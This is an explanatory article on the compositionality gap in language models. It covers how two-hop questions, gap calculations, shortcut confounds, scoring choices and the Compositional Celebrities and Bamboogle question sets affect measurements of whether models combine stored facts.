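# The compositionality gap in language models: what two-hop questions reveal about composition and shortcuts

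## What a two-hop question tests

A language model is a computer program that writes text by predicting what comes next. Its compositionality gap is how often it can answer two simple questions but still fails the question that joins them. For example, "In which country did the Summer Olympics take place in the year Scarlett Johansson was born?" joins two sub-questions, which ask what year Johansson was born (1984) and which country hosted the Summer Olympics that year (the United States). Researchers call this a two-hop question because answering it requires chaining two facts, and each fact is one hop.

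Ofir Press and colleagues named the compositionality gap in 2022. They tested OpenAI's GPT-3 family of language models on two-hop questions about celebrities and encyclopedic facts, according to *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (2025). Small models still show the gap. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested three models with between one and two billion parameters on 20 two-hop questions written for the study. Together, the models answered 119 of the 120 sub-questions correctly, but each model answered only 11 or 12 of the 20 two-hop questions correctly in their first phrasing.

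The usual notation treats a fact as a relation applied to an entity, where an entity is anything with a name, such as a person, a year or a country. If r1 is "year of birth" and e1 is Scarlett Johansson, then r1(e1) = e2, which is 1984. If r2 is "host country of the Summer Olympics", then r2(e2) = e3, the United States. Substituting the first equation into the second gives the composition:

r2(r1(e1)) = e3

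The table shows this example and a second one, the spouse of the performer of "Imagine", from *Hopping Too Late* (Biran, Gottesman and colleagues, 2024).

| Symbol | Name | Olympics question | Song question |
|---|---|---|---|
| e1 | head entity | Scarlett Johansson | "Imagine" |
| r1 | first relation | year of birth | performer |
| e2 | bridge entity | 1984 | John Lennon |
| r2 | second relation | host country of the Summer Olympics | spouse |
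| e3 | answer entity | United States | Yoko Ono |

The question describes the bridge entity ("the year Scarlett Johansson was born") but never names it. The notation assumes that each relation gives one value. A person has one year of birth but may have several children, so a chain through "child of" could have several bridges and several right answers. *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* (Yang, Kassner and colleagues, 2024) excludes such relations from its test for this reason.

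Other questions need more than one fact without forming a chain. *A Survey on Multi-hop Question Answering and Generation* (Mavi, Jangra and Jatowt, 2022) lists comparisons (has Argentina or Brazil won more football World Cups?) and intersections (who has won both an Olympic medal and a Nobel prize?). The look-ups for these questions can happen in any order. A two-hop question tests composition because the second look-up needs the result of the first.

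### How a model stores facts and produces an answer

A language model contains a very large set of numbers, called weights or parameters. During training, the model predicts missing or upcoming pieces of text, and an automatic procedure adjusts the weights after each batch to make the next predictions slightly better. Nobody enters facts by hand. After the model has trained on enough sentences about Scarlett Johansson, its weights make "1984" a likely continuation of "Scarlett Johansson was born in". Saying that a model "knows" a fact means only that it gives the right answer when asked.

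Roberts, Raffel and Shazeer (2020), in *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters*, measured how well a model can answer questions from the knowledge stored in its parameters. They further trained T5, a Google model, to answer quiz questions given only the question. Its score on TriviaQA, a collection of such questions, rose from 29.1 for the version with 220 million parameters to 50.1 for the version with 11 billion. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) collects estimates that models can store roughly 2 to 4 bits per parameter, so a model with a billion parameters could hold some 250 to 500 megabytes of knowledge. It also cites work in which researchers located and edited individual facts inside a model.

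To process a question, a model first splits the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The vectors then go through a stack of layers, 32 to 80 of them in the models that Biran and colleagues examined. Attention layers move information from one token's position to another's, and MLP layers process the information within each position, as *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) explains. The vector for a given token at a given layer is called a hidden state. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's hidden state into a probability for every possible next token. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) describes this step in full. One run through all the layers is called a forward pass and produces one token, which the model adds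 to the text before starting the next pass.

How a model is allowed to answer matters. In direct answering, the model has to complete a sentence such as "The Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born took place in", and the next token must begin the answer. If the model uses the year 1984 at all, the year exists only as a pattern in the hidden states. The model has to look up both the birth year and the host city in a single forward pass, and the year has to come first because a pass cannot go back to an earlier layer.

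In a chain of thought, by contrast, the model first writes out an intermediate step, for instance that Johansson was born in 1984. The year is now a token in the text, so the next pass processes it from the first layer up, and the model only has to answer a one-hop question. A test of silent composition (many papers say "latent reasoning") therefore has to exclude every response in which the model wrote the bridge entity before answering.

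### Two explanations of a correct answer

Suppose a model, answering directly, gives "United States". It may have composed the two facts by finding Scarlett Johansson's birth year, 1984, and using it to find the host country. Or it may have relied on an association. Johansson is American, many documents mention her and the United States together, and "United States" is a frequent answer to questions about countries. A model that has learned these patterns can answer correctly without using 1984. Yang and colleagues use the example to make this point.

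The second explanation includes memorization as well as vague guesses. The training text may contain the joined fact, and the model may have memorized it. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) notes that a model asked for the capital of the state where Dallas is located could have learned to output "Austin" without representing how Dallas, Texas and Austin are related. A model could also treat "spouse of the performer of" as a single relation that links "Imagine" directly to Yoko Ono, a possibility that Biran and colleagues raise before looking for evidence against it.

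Accuracy can distinguish these explanations only on questions where composition and association lead to different answers. For an American born in 1980, combining the two facts gives the Soviet Union, which hosted the Moscow Games, while the person's nationality suggests the United States. If a test set has few such questions, a model that composes and a model that associates will get nearly the same score. Answering both sub-questions correctly shows that a model has the two facts, but it may still reach the two-hop answer without using either.

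Wrong answers are sometimes more informative than correct ones. A typical error in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* was to give the bridge entity itself, such as answering "Denmark" when asked for the capital of Hamlet's country. The model may have completed only the first hop, but Hamlet and Denmark also occur together so often that an association between them would produce the same error.

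Both explanations can also be true of the same answer. In *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024) thought a single procedure was unlikely to govern a model's prediction. They expected a mixture, ranging from matching words that occur together to real multi-hop reasoning. When Lindsey and colleagues traced how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku completed the Dallas example, they found a two-step path through Texas alongside a shortcut.

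The difference matters when someone edits a model's weights, for example so that it gives 1980 as Johansson's year of birth. If the model composes, its answer to the Olympics question should change to the Soviet Union. If it relies on an association, its answer will stay the same, and anyone who wants a consistent model would have to find and correct every joined fact separately.

### Earlier tests with documents

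Researchers met the same problem before 2022 in reading comprehension tests, which supply documents along with the question. One large example, HotpotQA, has about 113,000 questions that paid contributors wrote from Wikipedia articles. In its standard form, each question comes with the two paragraphs its writer used and eight distractors. The designers intended each question to require both of the writer's paragraphs.

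Min, Wallace and colleagues (2019), in *Compositional Questions Do Not Necessitate Multi-hop Reasoning*, built a system that could not combine paragraphs. It read each one separately and returned the answer from the most promising one. It scored 67 on F1, a measure of word overlap with the correct answer that runs from 0 to 100, while the best system on their list scored just under 70. For example, one question asks for the former name of the animal whose habitat a Congolese nature reserve protects. The intended route goes from the reserve to the bonobo, then to its former name, "pygmy chimpanzee", but only one of the ten paragraphs describes an animal, so a system can find the answer without using the reserve.

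Graduate students also did well with one of the two essential paragraphs missing, scoring 82.1 compared with 87.4 when they had all ten paragraphs. When the researchers checked 100 bridge questions by hand, they judged that only 27 required two hops. Better distractors cut the system's score to 46.8, but it recovered to 60.1 after training on distractors of the new kind.

Chen and Durrett (2019), in *Understanding Dataset Design Choices for Multi-hop Reasoning*, reached a similar result by scoring every sentence on its own. Their best model found a sentence containing the answer for 57% of questions in HotpotQA and 66% in WikiHop, a multiple-choice test. Finding the right sentence is easier than answering the question, so these figures overstate how well the model could answer. Stronger evidence comes from a model that saw WikiHop's questions and answer options without the documents. It chose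 correctly 59.7% of the time, while the best published system in their comparison reached 64.8%.

Such experiments show that a shortcut exists, but not whether ordinary systems take it. Tang, Ng and Tung (2020), in *Do Multi-Hop Question Answering Systems Know How to Answer the Single-Hop Sub-Questions?*, came closer to answering this by also asking the sub-questions. They checked 1,000 HotpotQA questions by hand and tested three leading systems. When a system answered the joined question correctly, it failed at least one sub-question 50 to 60% of the time. Their counts give 38 to 49% under a more lenient rule for matching answers. One joined question asked when Guns N' Roses made a promo for a film in which Arnold Schwarzenegger plays a former New York detective. The system correctly answered 1999, but named the wrong film when asked the sub-question.

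Jiang, Araki and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding and Improving Zero-shot Multi-hop Reasoning in Generative Question Answering*, extended the method to models that write their own answers. They tested UnifiedQA, which answered from its weights alone, and RAG, which also received relevant passages. They trained both models on single-hop and multi-hop questions, then sorted the results by which sub-questions each model had answered correctly.

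| Sub-questions answered correctly | Joined question correct, UnifiedQA | Joined question correct, RAG |
|---|---|---|
| neither | 4% | 20% |
| first only | 8% | 15% |
| second only | 46% | 75% |
| both | 85% | 88% |

In the remaining 15% and 12% of cases in the bottom row, a model answered both parts correctly but got the whole question wrong. The compositionality gap measures this kind of failure. One such question was who was president in 2011 of the country where Corona beer is made. The model correctly gave Mexico as the country and Felipe Calderón as Mexico's president, but it answered the combined question with Juan Manuel Santos, who was president of Colombia.

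The row above it is stranger, because a model that composes should nearly always fail when it gets the first hop wrong, yet UnifiedQA succeeded almost half the time. Part of this can be explained without a shortcut, since some of these questions have several intermediate answers and a model need not know them all. But success rates were even higher on the questions that form a simple chain, at 61% for UnifiedQA and 92% for RAG. A model's answer can also change with the wording, so a wrong sub-answer does not prove a shortcut in any single case, but wording is a weak explanation for rates this high across thousands of questions.

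### When the facts must come from the weights

Roberts and colleagues called their task closed-book question answering, after exams in which students may not consult anything. The trick that solved the bonobo question doesn't work here, because the model is no longer given ten paragraphs to choose from. A system that answers wrongly with the documents at hand has failed to find the facts or to combine them, but a closed-book system may also never have learned them. The tester therefore has to ask the sub-questions too, and look only at cases where the model gets both right.

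Shortcuts are also harder to trace in a closed-book test than in a reading test. In a reading test they come from the paragraphs, which anyone can inspect and replace, but in a closed-book test they come from the training text, which outsiders cannot access for most widely used models. Outsiders therefore cannot count how often Scarlett Johansson and the United States appeared together. In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) give this lack of access as their reason for training a small model from scratch on invented symbols, where memorized answers and chance correlations cannot go unnoticed.

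Composition itself is also much harder from memory. *ImplicitHop* (Detkov, Karish and colleagues, 2026) compared composition from the prompt with composition from memory in three large recent models from the DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron families, with written reasoning switched off. When the prompt stated the facts under invented names, so that the models could not rely on memory, and mixed them with 16 decoy chains, all three models composed 100% of the two-hop chains. When the prompt contained only the question, accuracy fell to between 37 and 64%, even though the test included only chains whose individual facts the model could recall. These models can evidently follow a two-step chain without writing anything down, so a failure on a closed-book question does not mean that they cannot chain facts. The difficulty is retrieving one fact from the weights and using it, within the same pass,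 to retrieve another.

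## How the compositionality gap is calculated

The calculation needs a list of two-hop questions, the two sub-questions that belong to each one, and the correct answers to all three. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, give example prompts about an invented couple, Russ and Hay, which fit the four steps well:

1. Ask both sub-questions separately: "Who is Russ married to?" (Hay) and "In which city was Hay born?" (Showing, an invented city).
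2. Keep the case only if both answers are right.
3. Ask the two-hop question, "In which city was Russ's spouse born?", and instruct the model to give the answer with no other text.
4. Count the kept cases in which the two-hop answer is wrong, and divide by the number of kept cases.

As a formula:

compositionality gap = (both sub-questions right, two-hop question wrong) / (both sub-questions right)

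Step 2 drops every question for which the model got a sub-question wrong, even if it answered the two-hop question correctly. These correct answers are a sign of shortcuts, but they do not affect the gap.

### A worked example

Suppose a test has 1,000 two-hop questions. The model answers both sub-questions correctly for 600 of them, but gets the two-hop question wrong for 240 of those 600, so the compositionality gap is 240/600, or 40%. Dividing by all 1,000 questions would give 24%, but that total includes 400 questions for which the model lacked at least one fact, and those cannot show whether it can combine facts.

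Published definitions do not always make the denominator clear. The text of *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* defines the gap as the proportion of examples in which a model gets both hops right and the composition wrong, which could mean the 24%. The caption to its results makes clear that the study divides by the number of examples with all hops known. The study also sets a stricter condition for some tasks. For example, a model can give the Spanish word for the opposite of "bogus" by finding the opposite first or translating first, and the study counts the hops as known only if the model can manage both routes.

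*Composition Collapse* (Yu, Xing and colleagues, 2026) describes the gap as the drop from single-hop to multi-hop accuracy, which is a different quantity. If the model in the example answers 80% of the first sub-questions and 75% of the second ones correctly, and its errors are independent, it answers both correctly for 60% of the two-hop questions. Even if it combined every such pair correctly, it would score about 60% on the two-hop questions, well below its single-hop accuracy, although its compositionality gap would be zero.

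Some of the 360 correct answers may also be guesses. Biran and colleagues test for this by asking the question again with the head entity or the first relation missing. If the model still answers 200 of the 360 correctly without the person's name, removing those 200 from both counts leaves 160 correct answers among 400 cases and raises the gap to 60%.

| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
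| Composition failures as a share of all questions | 240/1,000 | 24% |
| Compositionality gap | 240/600 | 40% |
| Gap without guessable answers | 240/400 | 60% |
| Latent composability | 160/400 | 40% |

The two results of 40% are a coincidence: one counts failures and the other counts successes.

The number of failures stays at 240 throughout. In their shortcut-free test, Yang and colleagues exclude a question as guessable only if the model answered the full two-hop question correctly, so the exclusion can raise the gap but not lower it. It may also remove too many questions, because a model that would guess "United States" without the name may still have combined the facts when it had the name. If the model composed the other 160 answers, it failed to compose between 40% of the 600 pairs (if it also composed all 200 excluded answers) and 73% (if it composed none of them, which makes 440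 failures).

A reader can't always calculate a gap from published counts of right and wrong answers. Biran and colleagues list 388 correct and 351 incorrect cases for LLaMA 2 7B, a Meta model with seven billion parameters. The incorrect cases make up just under half of the total, but that share is not the compositionality gap because the two groups were selected differently. The researchers checked both sub-questions for the incorrect cases but only the first for the correct cases. They also sampled up to 100 correct cases for each type of bridge entity, but only up to 50 incorrect ones. The groups do suit the study's purpose, which was to compare what happens inside the model.

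The precision of the measured gap also depends on the number of known pairs. A gap of 40% has a 95% margin of error of about four percentage points when it is calculated from 600 known pairs, but with only 20, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 22% to 61%.

### What Press and colleagues found about size

Press and colleagues calculated the gap for GPT-3 models of different sizes. Single-hop accuracy rose faster with size than two-hop accuracy, so the gap did not shrink, as Yang and colleagues report in their study of LLaMA 2 models. *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* (Karmim, Martí and colleagues, 2026) reports that the gap persisted up to 175 billion parameters.

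Larger models can answer more two-hop questions correctly even if the gap stays constant. If a small model has 100 known pairs and composes 60, and a larger one has 600 and composes 360, the larger model gives six times as many correct answers, but both have a gap of 40%. The gap narrows if composed pairs grow by a larger percentage than known pairs, stays level if the percentages are equal, and widens if composed pairs grow by a smaller percentage. For example, if known pairs rise from 200 to 800 and composed pairs rise from 120 to 560, the gap falls from 40% to 30%, even though composed pairs increase by only 440 and known pairs by 600.

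The GPT-3 finding was surprising because size improves so many other abilities, and it suggested that learning more facts would not by itself enable a model to combine them. It does not hold for every later model family and task. *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* reports a gap that falls with size in Llama 3 and OLMo 2. The GPT-3 result also does not necessarily show a lack of progress, because each model's gap is calculated only on the questions whose parts that model answers correctly.

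### Why two models' gaps are hard to compare

Suppose a small model answers both sub-questions correctly for 200 two-hop questions, and gets 120 of those two-hop questions right. Its compositionality gap is 40%, the share it gets wrong. A large model answers both sub-questions correctly for 800 two-hop questions, including the same 200, and gets 400 of the 800 right, so its gap is 50%. On the shared 200, the large model gets 150 right, compared with the small model's 120, so its larger gap doesn't show that it is worse at combining facts.

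| Pairs | Small model composes | Large model composes |
|---|---|---|
| 200 pairs that both models know | 120 (60%) | 150 (75%) |
| 600 pairs that only the large model knows | not counted | 250 (42%) |
| All pairs the model knows | 120 of 200 (60%) | 400 of 800 (50%) |

The large model does better on the pairs of single-hop questions that both models answer correctly. Its overall percentage is lower because it also answers 600 pairs that the small model does not, and it gets the two-hop questions built from those pairs right less often. Perhaps they involve obscure people who appear in the training data just often enough for the model to answer simple questions about them. These pairs don't count toward the small model's percentage. In the same way, a gap that stays flat across the GPT-3 family could hide an improvement on any fixed set of questions.

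Real results show the same kind of reversal on a small scale. In the shortcut-free test by Yang and colleagues, OpenAI's GPT-4o composed 438 pairs and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet composed 434, but Claude had the higher latent composability, 8.4% against 7.6%. These percentages imply that fewer questions counted for Claude, about 5,200 compared with about 5,800 for GPT-4o.

Yang and colleagues address this by using the same questions for every model. They keep a question only if every model in the comparison answers both sub-questions correctly. They drop it if it is guessable or unusable for any model, for example because the model wrote down the bridge entity before the answer. They call the resulting percentage comparative latent composability. In the invented example, it is 60% for the small model and 75% for the large one.

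The shared set can be much smaller than either model's own. GPT-4o composed 118 more of the shared questions than its smaller version, GPT-4o mini, a difference of 6.7 percentage points. That implies roughly 1,760 shared questions, less than a third of the number that counted for GPT-4o alone. Adding a weaker model would shrink the set further and could change the figures for the models already being compared. The facts that every model knows are likely to be the famous ones, so the comparison is weak evidence of how the best model handles obscure facts.

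Yu and colleagues also built a test of 360 questions about the order of historical events, using 113 facts that three models with seven or eight billion parameters could all reliably recall. Mistral-7B failed 60 of the questions, Qwen2.5-7B failed 39, and Qwen3-8B failed none. Since all three could recall the facts, missing knowledge is a poor explanation for the differences. Qwen3-8B still makes composition errors, but this set was too easy to reveal them. On a second set, which mixed science with history, it failed 21 of the 100 questions whose facts it could recall.

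Even when all models are tested on the same questions, their results depend on the mix of question types. Models compose some types far more often than others, so adding more questions of an easy type raises the percentage that every model composes.

### What counts as knowing a fact

The formula treats a correct sub-answer as proof that the model knows the fact, but testers usually ask each sub-question only once, in one wording. If the model would have answered a different wording incorrectly, it may fail the two-hop question because it can't retrieve the fact reliably. The tester will still record this as a failure of composition.

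Yu and colleagues therefore asked for each fact in four paraphrases and required a correct answer every time. This removed 15 to 44% of the cases that had passed the usual test, depending on the model, and lowered the failure rate by 2.5 to 9.8 percentage points. Suppose the stricter test removes 120 of the 600 pairs in the earlier example, including 80 of the 240 failures. That leaves 160 failures among 480 pairs, and the gap drops from 40% to 33%. So unreliable knowledge explained part of the gap in these results, but most of the gap remained.

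The stricter rule leaves few cases to test. For questions that combine two facts, only 25 cases remained for Qwen2.5-7B, so its failure rate of 12% represents three wrong answers. Models that had not yet been trained to follow instructions met the rule in fewer than five cases at every chain length, too few to give a usable failure rate.

Lucky guesses on sub-questions also distort the gap. A model that has not learned who hosted the 1984 Summer Olympics may say "United States" because it is a common answer, and the question then enters the denominator. If the model gets the two-hop question wrong, the tester counts a failure of composition although one of the facts was missing, which makes the gap too large. If the same guess also produces the right two-hop answer, the tester counts a success, which makes the gap too small. Paraphrases do not solve this, because a model that guesses the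 most common answer will often make the same guess each time. The check for guessable answers helps only with the second error, since it applies only to two-hop questions the model got right.

The gap also depends on how the two-hop question is worded. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Qwen3-1.7B answered every single-hop question in the 20 chains correctly. It composed 12 chains in one phrasing and 14 in another, so its gap was 40% or 30% depending on the wording. Gemma-3-1B composed 11 chains in each phrasing, but only nine were the same in both.

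### Scoring the answers

Most tests use exact match, which compares the model's text with a list of accepted answers. In Yang and colleagues' version, a program first standardizes capital letters, accents and punctuation, then looks for any accepted name of the entity in the output, so both "US" and "United States" count. A model could therefore list several candidates and be marked right if one of them fits. For example, when asked for the national anthem of a person's country of birth, one model produced a numbered list of three anthems. The researchers exclude such cases.

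Scoring can also be too strict. When the scorer wrongly rejects a two-hop answer, it adds a failure, which always increases the gap. When it wrongly rejects a sub-answer, the whole question drops out of the calculation, which can raise or lower the gap.

Yu and colleagues reviewed 251 apparent failures and classified 70 of them (28%) as scoring or format problems, in which the model's reasoning was mostly correct. Some of the remaining 181 are also questionable. For example, when asked "What happened after Sputnik 1 but before the moon landing?", a model answered with Yuri Gagarin's flight. The flight took place in 1961, between the two events, but the study counted the answer as a failure of composition because the expected answer was the Cuban Missile Crisis. In another 27 of the 251 cases, the model declined to answer, which the prompt explicitly allowed. Whether these cases count as failures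 to combine facts or just as caution depends on how failure is defined.

Grading errors can inflate the measured gap. *Solving Every Step Is Not Enough* (2026), a study of multi-step mathematics, reports a composition gap for 33 to 48% of its problem families, depending on the model. A family is a problem together with the intermediate results that lead to it. Another language model reviewed the families with a gap and attributed 22 to 29% of them to grading or format errors, such as a correct answer that the grading program could not read. Excluding these cases lowers the range to 24 to 37%.

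A language model used as the judge also makes errors. Yu and colleagues compared their judge, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, with a human on 225 answers, and it accepted only about 57% of the answers that the human accepted. Its usual error rate is probably lower, because they deliberately chose many difficult cases for the comparison. But since the judge rejects some answers that a human would accept, their failure rates are too high.

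### How the prompt changes the result

A prompt has to specify what kind of answer the model should give. Press and colleagues did this by putting a few solved examples, known as few-shot examples, before the question. Yang and colleagues used a written instruction instead, because the choice of examples can bias the answers.

*How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* relies on examples more heavily than most studies. Its prompts contain ten solved examples that give only an input and an output, such as the song "Heartbreak Hotel" and the year 1935. The model has to infer that 1935 is the year the song's artist, Elvis Presley, was born. A model that could combine the facts may therefore still answer wrongly because it inferred the wrong task. Changing the layout of the examples made no significant difference for a Llama 3 model with three billion parameters. But when the prompt included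 an instruction such as "Add 100, multiply by 2", the gap fell more steeply with model size, and the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 came much closer to closing it.

Models trained to be helpful tend to explain their answers, so a test of direct answering needs an instruction to give only the answer. Yang and colleagues tried several formats by hand and chose a fill-in-the-blank task with an instruction not to explain the answer. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's latent composability was 8.4% with this standard instruction, and 6.1% when they instead told it to think step by step "only internally" and to use the bridge entity.

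Some models write the bridge entity anyway. Yang and colleagues check for this only when the final answer is correct, and exclude the cases they find, so this rule, like the one for guessable answers, removes only successes. If a model writes the bridge entity and gets the answer wrong, the case still counts as a failure, even though the model did not answer directly.

Yu and colleagues use a more permissive prompt that asks for one to four sentences of reasoning before the answer. A model can write down the dates of two events and then compare them. Their failure rates therefore measure composition with some written help, and are not directly comparable with gaps from tests of direct answering.

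## The two question sets: Compositional Celebrities and Bamboogle

Press and colleagues made two sets of two-hop questions. Compositional Celebrities has 8,693 questions, which a program generated from templates about the birthplaces and birth years of famous people. Bamboogle has 125, which people wrote one at a time from Wikipedia articles. Bamboogle covers many kinds of question, while Compositional Celebrities repeats a few, but Bamboogle is too small to give a precise result.

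### Compositional Celebrities

Yang and colleagues counted the questions in each of the set's 17 categories. Fourteen categories ask for a fact about a person's country of birth and have 468 questions each. The other three ask about the person's year of birth and have 725, 708 and 708 questions. The table groups the categories and shows what the answers would be for Scarlett Johansson, who was born in New York City in 1984.

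| Second hop | Categories | Questions | Example answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| country's name in another language | Estonian, Japanese, Russian, Spanish, Urdu | 2,340 | Estados Unidos (Spanish) |
| country's currency | name, abbreviation, symbol | 1,404 | US dollar, USD, $ |
| country's codes | telephone code, internet domain, ISO numeric code | 1,404 | +1, .us, 840 |
| country's geography | capital, latitude, longitude | 1,404 | Washington, D.C. (capital) |
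| person linked to the year | Masters golf champion, Nobel laureate in literature, US president | 2,141 | Ben Crenshaw, Jaroslav Seifert, Ronald Reagan |

The design joins two facts that are each easy to find but that people have little reason to state together. Many web pages give Johansson's country of birth, and many give the calling code of the United States, but hardly anyone would write down the calling code of the country where she was born. A model that answers correctly would then have to combine the two facts, since it could not have memorized a sentence that states the answer.

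Yang and colleagues point out that Press and colleagues assumed this without checking it against counts from training text. A person and the right answer can also appear in the same document for unrelated reasons, and Yang and colleagues found at least one such document for 85% of the questions.

Templates make a large test easy to build. Each question combines two stored facts, so the sub-questions and their answers are already known, and adding one celebrity adds 14 birthplace questions. But the questions are less varied than 17 categories would suggest. Every head entity is a celebrity, and the first hop is always to a country or year of birth. About 75% of questions have a country as the bridge entity. More than a quarter ask for a country's name in another language, so their second hop is closer to translation than to recalling a fact about the world.

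Shalev, Feder and Goldstein (2024), in *Distributional reasoning in LLMs*, used the birthplace questions to study what happens inside models. They list the similar structure of their questions as a limitation and note that a different structure could change the results. Their selection is even narrower than the full set, because their method cannot handle years and they used only questions with a country as the bridge.

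The proportions of the categories affect the score. Suppose a model can recall all the facts and correctly answers 80% of the questions with a country as the bridge, but only 10% of those with a year. It would score 63% on Compositional Celebrities. If the proportions were reversed, with a year as the bridge in three-quarters of the questions, it would score 27%.

Some templates also measure something other than composition. Shalev and colleagues list the original wording of the longitude question, which refers to a person's "birthplace" although the expected answer is the longitude of the country. For Johansson, a model could reasonably give the longitude of New York City, about 74 degrees west, which is more than 20 degrees from the middle of the country. The tester would record a failure to combine facts, even though the answer only reflected a different interpretation of the question.

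With other templates, a model can make a mistake and still answer correctly. The Spanish name of Argentina is "Argentina", so for anyone born there, a model that stops after the first hop still gives the right answer. A model that confuses Canada with the United States would also give the right calling code and currency symbol, because the two countries share both.

### How many separate tests the questions provide

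The set's estimates are less precise than its size suggests, because the questions reuse the same facts. Shalev and colleagues count 117 countries among the bridge entities of the birthplace questions. With 14 attributes per country, the 6,552 questions use at most 117 × 14 = 1,638 distinct second-hop facts, so each fact appears in at least four questions on average. The first-hop facts repeat more often, since each person's country of birth is used in 14 questions. If a model gets one person's country wrong, all 14 drop out of the calculation.

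The birth-year questions are at least as repetitive. Even if the celebrities' birth years covered a full century, there would be only 300 second-hop facts for 2,141 questions, or about seven questions per fact. The president category has especially few possible answers, since only eleven presidents, from Franklin Roosevelt to Bill Clinton, held office from 1934 to 2000.

A model is likely to get questions that share a fact right or wrong together. For example, if it has trouble retrieving one singer's country of birth within a forward pass, it will probably fail most of the 14 questions about that singer. The usual margin of error is too small here because it assumes that questions are independent. The next table shows how much the 95% margin could grow for a model that gets half of the birthplace questions right, assuming for simplicity that all groups are the same size.

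| Questions that succeed or fail together | Independent tests | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| none | 6,552 | ±1.2 points |
| those with the same second-hop fact | 1,638 | ±2.4 points |
| those about the same person | 468 | ±4.5 points |
| those about people from the same country | 117 | ±9.1 points |

The true margin probably lies between the first row and the last. In the most extreme case, the 6,552 questions would be slightly less informative than 125 independent ones. The margin could be even wider if the groups are very unequal, with a few countries accounting for most of the celebrities.

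A larger list of celebrities would narrow these margins, but it would not show how well a model combines other kinds of facts. For example, a model that is good at going from a person to a country might be poor at going from a company to its founder, and adding more birthplace questions would not reveal this.

### How people wrote Bamboogle

Bamboogle addresses this lack of variety. *ParallelSearch* (Zhao, Yu and colleagues, 2025) reports that Bamboogle's writers read random Wikipedia articles and joined two unrelated facts about the subject of an article. For instance, the article on Voyager 2 mentions that it was the first probe to approach Uranus and that it was launched on a Titan IIIE rocket. Together, these facts give the question "What rocket was the first spacecraft that ever approached Uranus launched on?" Uranus is the head entity, Voyager 2 is the bridge entity, and Titan IIIE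 is the answer entity.

The writers then tried each question in a search engine and kept it only if the engine did not show the correct answer in a featured snippet, the box of text above the ordinary results. Su, Le and colleagues (2023) write in *Semi-Structured Chain-of-Thought* that the questions cover various categories and had not appeared on the web before.

The search filter removes two-hop questions whose answers are easy to find online, but it cannot rule out shortcuts. Both facts in a question come from one Wikipedia article, so the head entity and the answer entity will usually appear together there, and Wikipedia is a common source of training text. Training text about Voyager 2, for example, probably includes a document that mentions both "Uranus" and "Titan IIIE". Yang and colleagues exclude such questions from their own test, so their rule would probably remove most of Bamboogle.

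Still, Bamboogle's variety means that a model cannot get a high score by handling only one or two relations well, and solved examples in the prompt do not reveal which relation the next question will use. The 125 questions also share few facts, so they are nearly independent tests. A badly worded question does not affect the others, unlike a flawed template in Compositional Celebrities, which affects hundreds of questions.

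### What 125 questions can show

Each question in Bamboogle is worth 0.8 percentage points. For a model that answers half of them correctly, the 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 125) ≈ 0.088

or about 9 points in either direction. A score of 50% is therefore compatible with a true accuracy anywhere from 41 to 59% on questions of this kind. Halving the margin would take four times as many questions, or 500.

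The compositionality gap is even less precise because it uses only the known pairs. With 60 known pairs, a gap of 50% has a margin of error of about 13 points, too wide to detect a change of a few points from one model size to the next.

Comparing two models on the same questions helps, since both face the same easy and hard cases, but a small lead could still be due to chance. Suppose two models disagree on 20 questions, with one right and the other wrong each time. One would have to be right on at least 15 to pass the usual 5% test for statistical significance, which is a lead of ten questions, or 8 percentage points.

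Studies also score Bamboogle differently. It has no official scoring program, and Press and colleagues had people judge the answers. Su and colleagues used the scoring program from another question set, MuSiQue. Zhao and colleagues used exact match, while Jiang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *OptiSet*, accepted any response that contained the expected answer. The response "It was a Titan IIIE rocket" would pass the *OptiSet* rule but fail a strict exact match. Because Bamboogle has only 125 questions, a handful of such cases can change a score by several points.

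### How Bamboogle became a test for search agents

In 2025 and 2026, researchers who build search agents used Bamboogle as a standard test. A search agent is a language model that can query a search engine and read the results before it answers. For the Uranus question, an agent might search for the first spacecraft to approach the planet, read that it was Voyager 2, and then search for the rocket that launched it.

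Bamboogle suits this purpose well because its answers are on Wikipedia but a single search did not find them when its writers tried, so an agent often has to search more than once. Its small size also keeps costs down. Su and colleagues cite the price of Google searches as a reason for rerunning only the best earlier method on Bamboogle. That method, self-ask, prompts a model to pose follow-up questions that a search engine can answer. Press and colleagues introduced it along with Bamboogle.

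Zhao and colleagues trained agents based on Qwen2.5-7B to split questions into parts and search for independent parts at the same time. Their better version scored 46.8% on Bamboogle, and an earlier agent called StepSearch scored 46.7%. Bamboogle has 125 questions, so the difference is about an eighth of one question. Neither percentage matches a whole number of correct answers, so both are probably averages over several runs. A model of the same size that could reason in writing but not search scored just over 29%.

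These scores do not measure the compositionality gap, which concerns answers from memory. When an agent searches for Voyager 2's rocket, it writes the bridge entity into the query, and the remaining question has only one hop. The facts do not have to be in the model's weights, and the testers do not report how often the model could answer both sub-questions from memory. A wrong answer may come from a poor query, an irrelevant search result or a misread passage. Zhao and colleagues even reduce an agent's reward during training if it answers without searching, to discourage answers from memory.

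In Su and colleagues' tests, Llama 2 70B's score on Bamboogle depended heavily on what the model was allowed to do. It scored about 23% when it gave the answer directly, 42% when it wrote out the steps and filled them in from memory, and 57% when it could also use text from the web. Even the direct-answer score includes questions for which the model lacked a fact.

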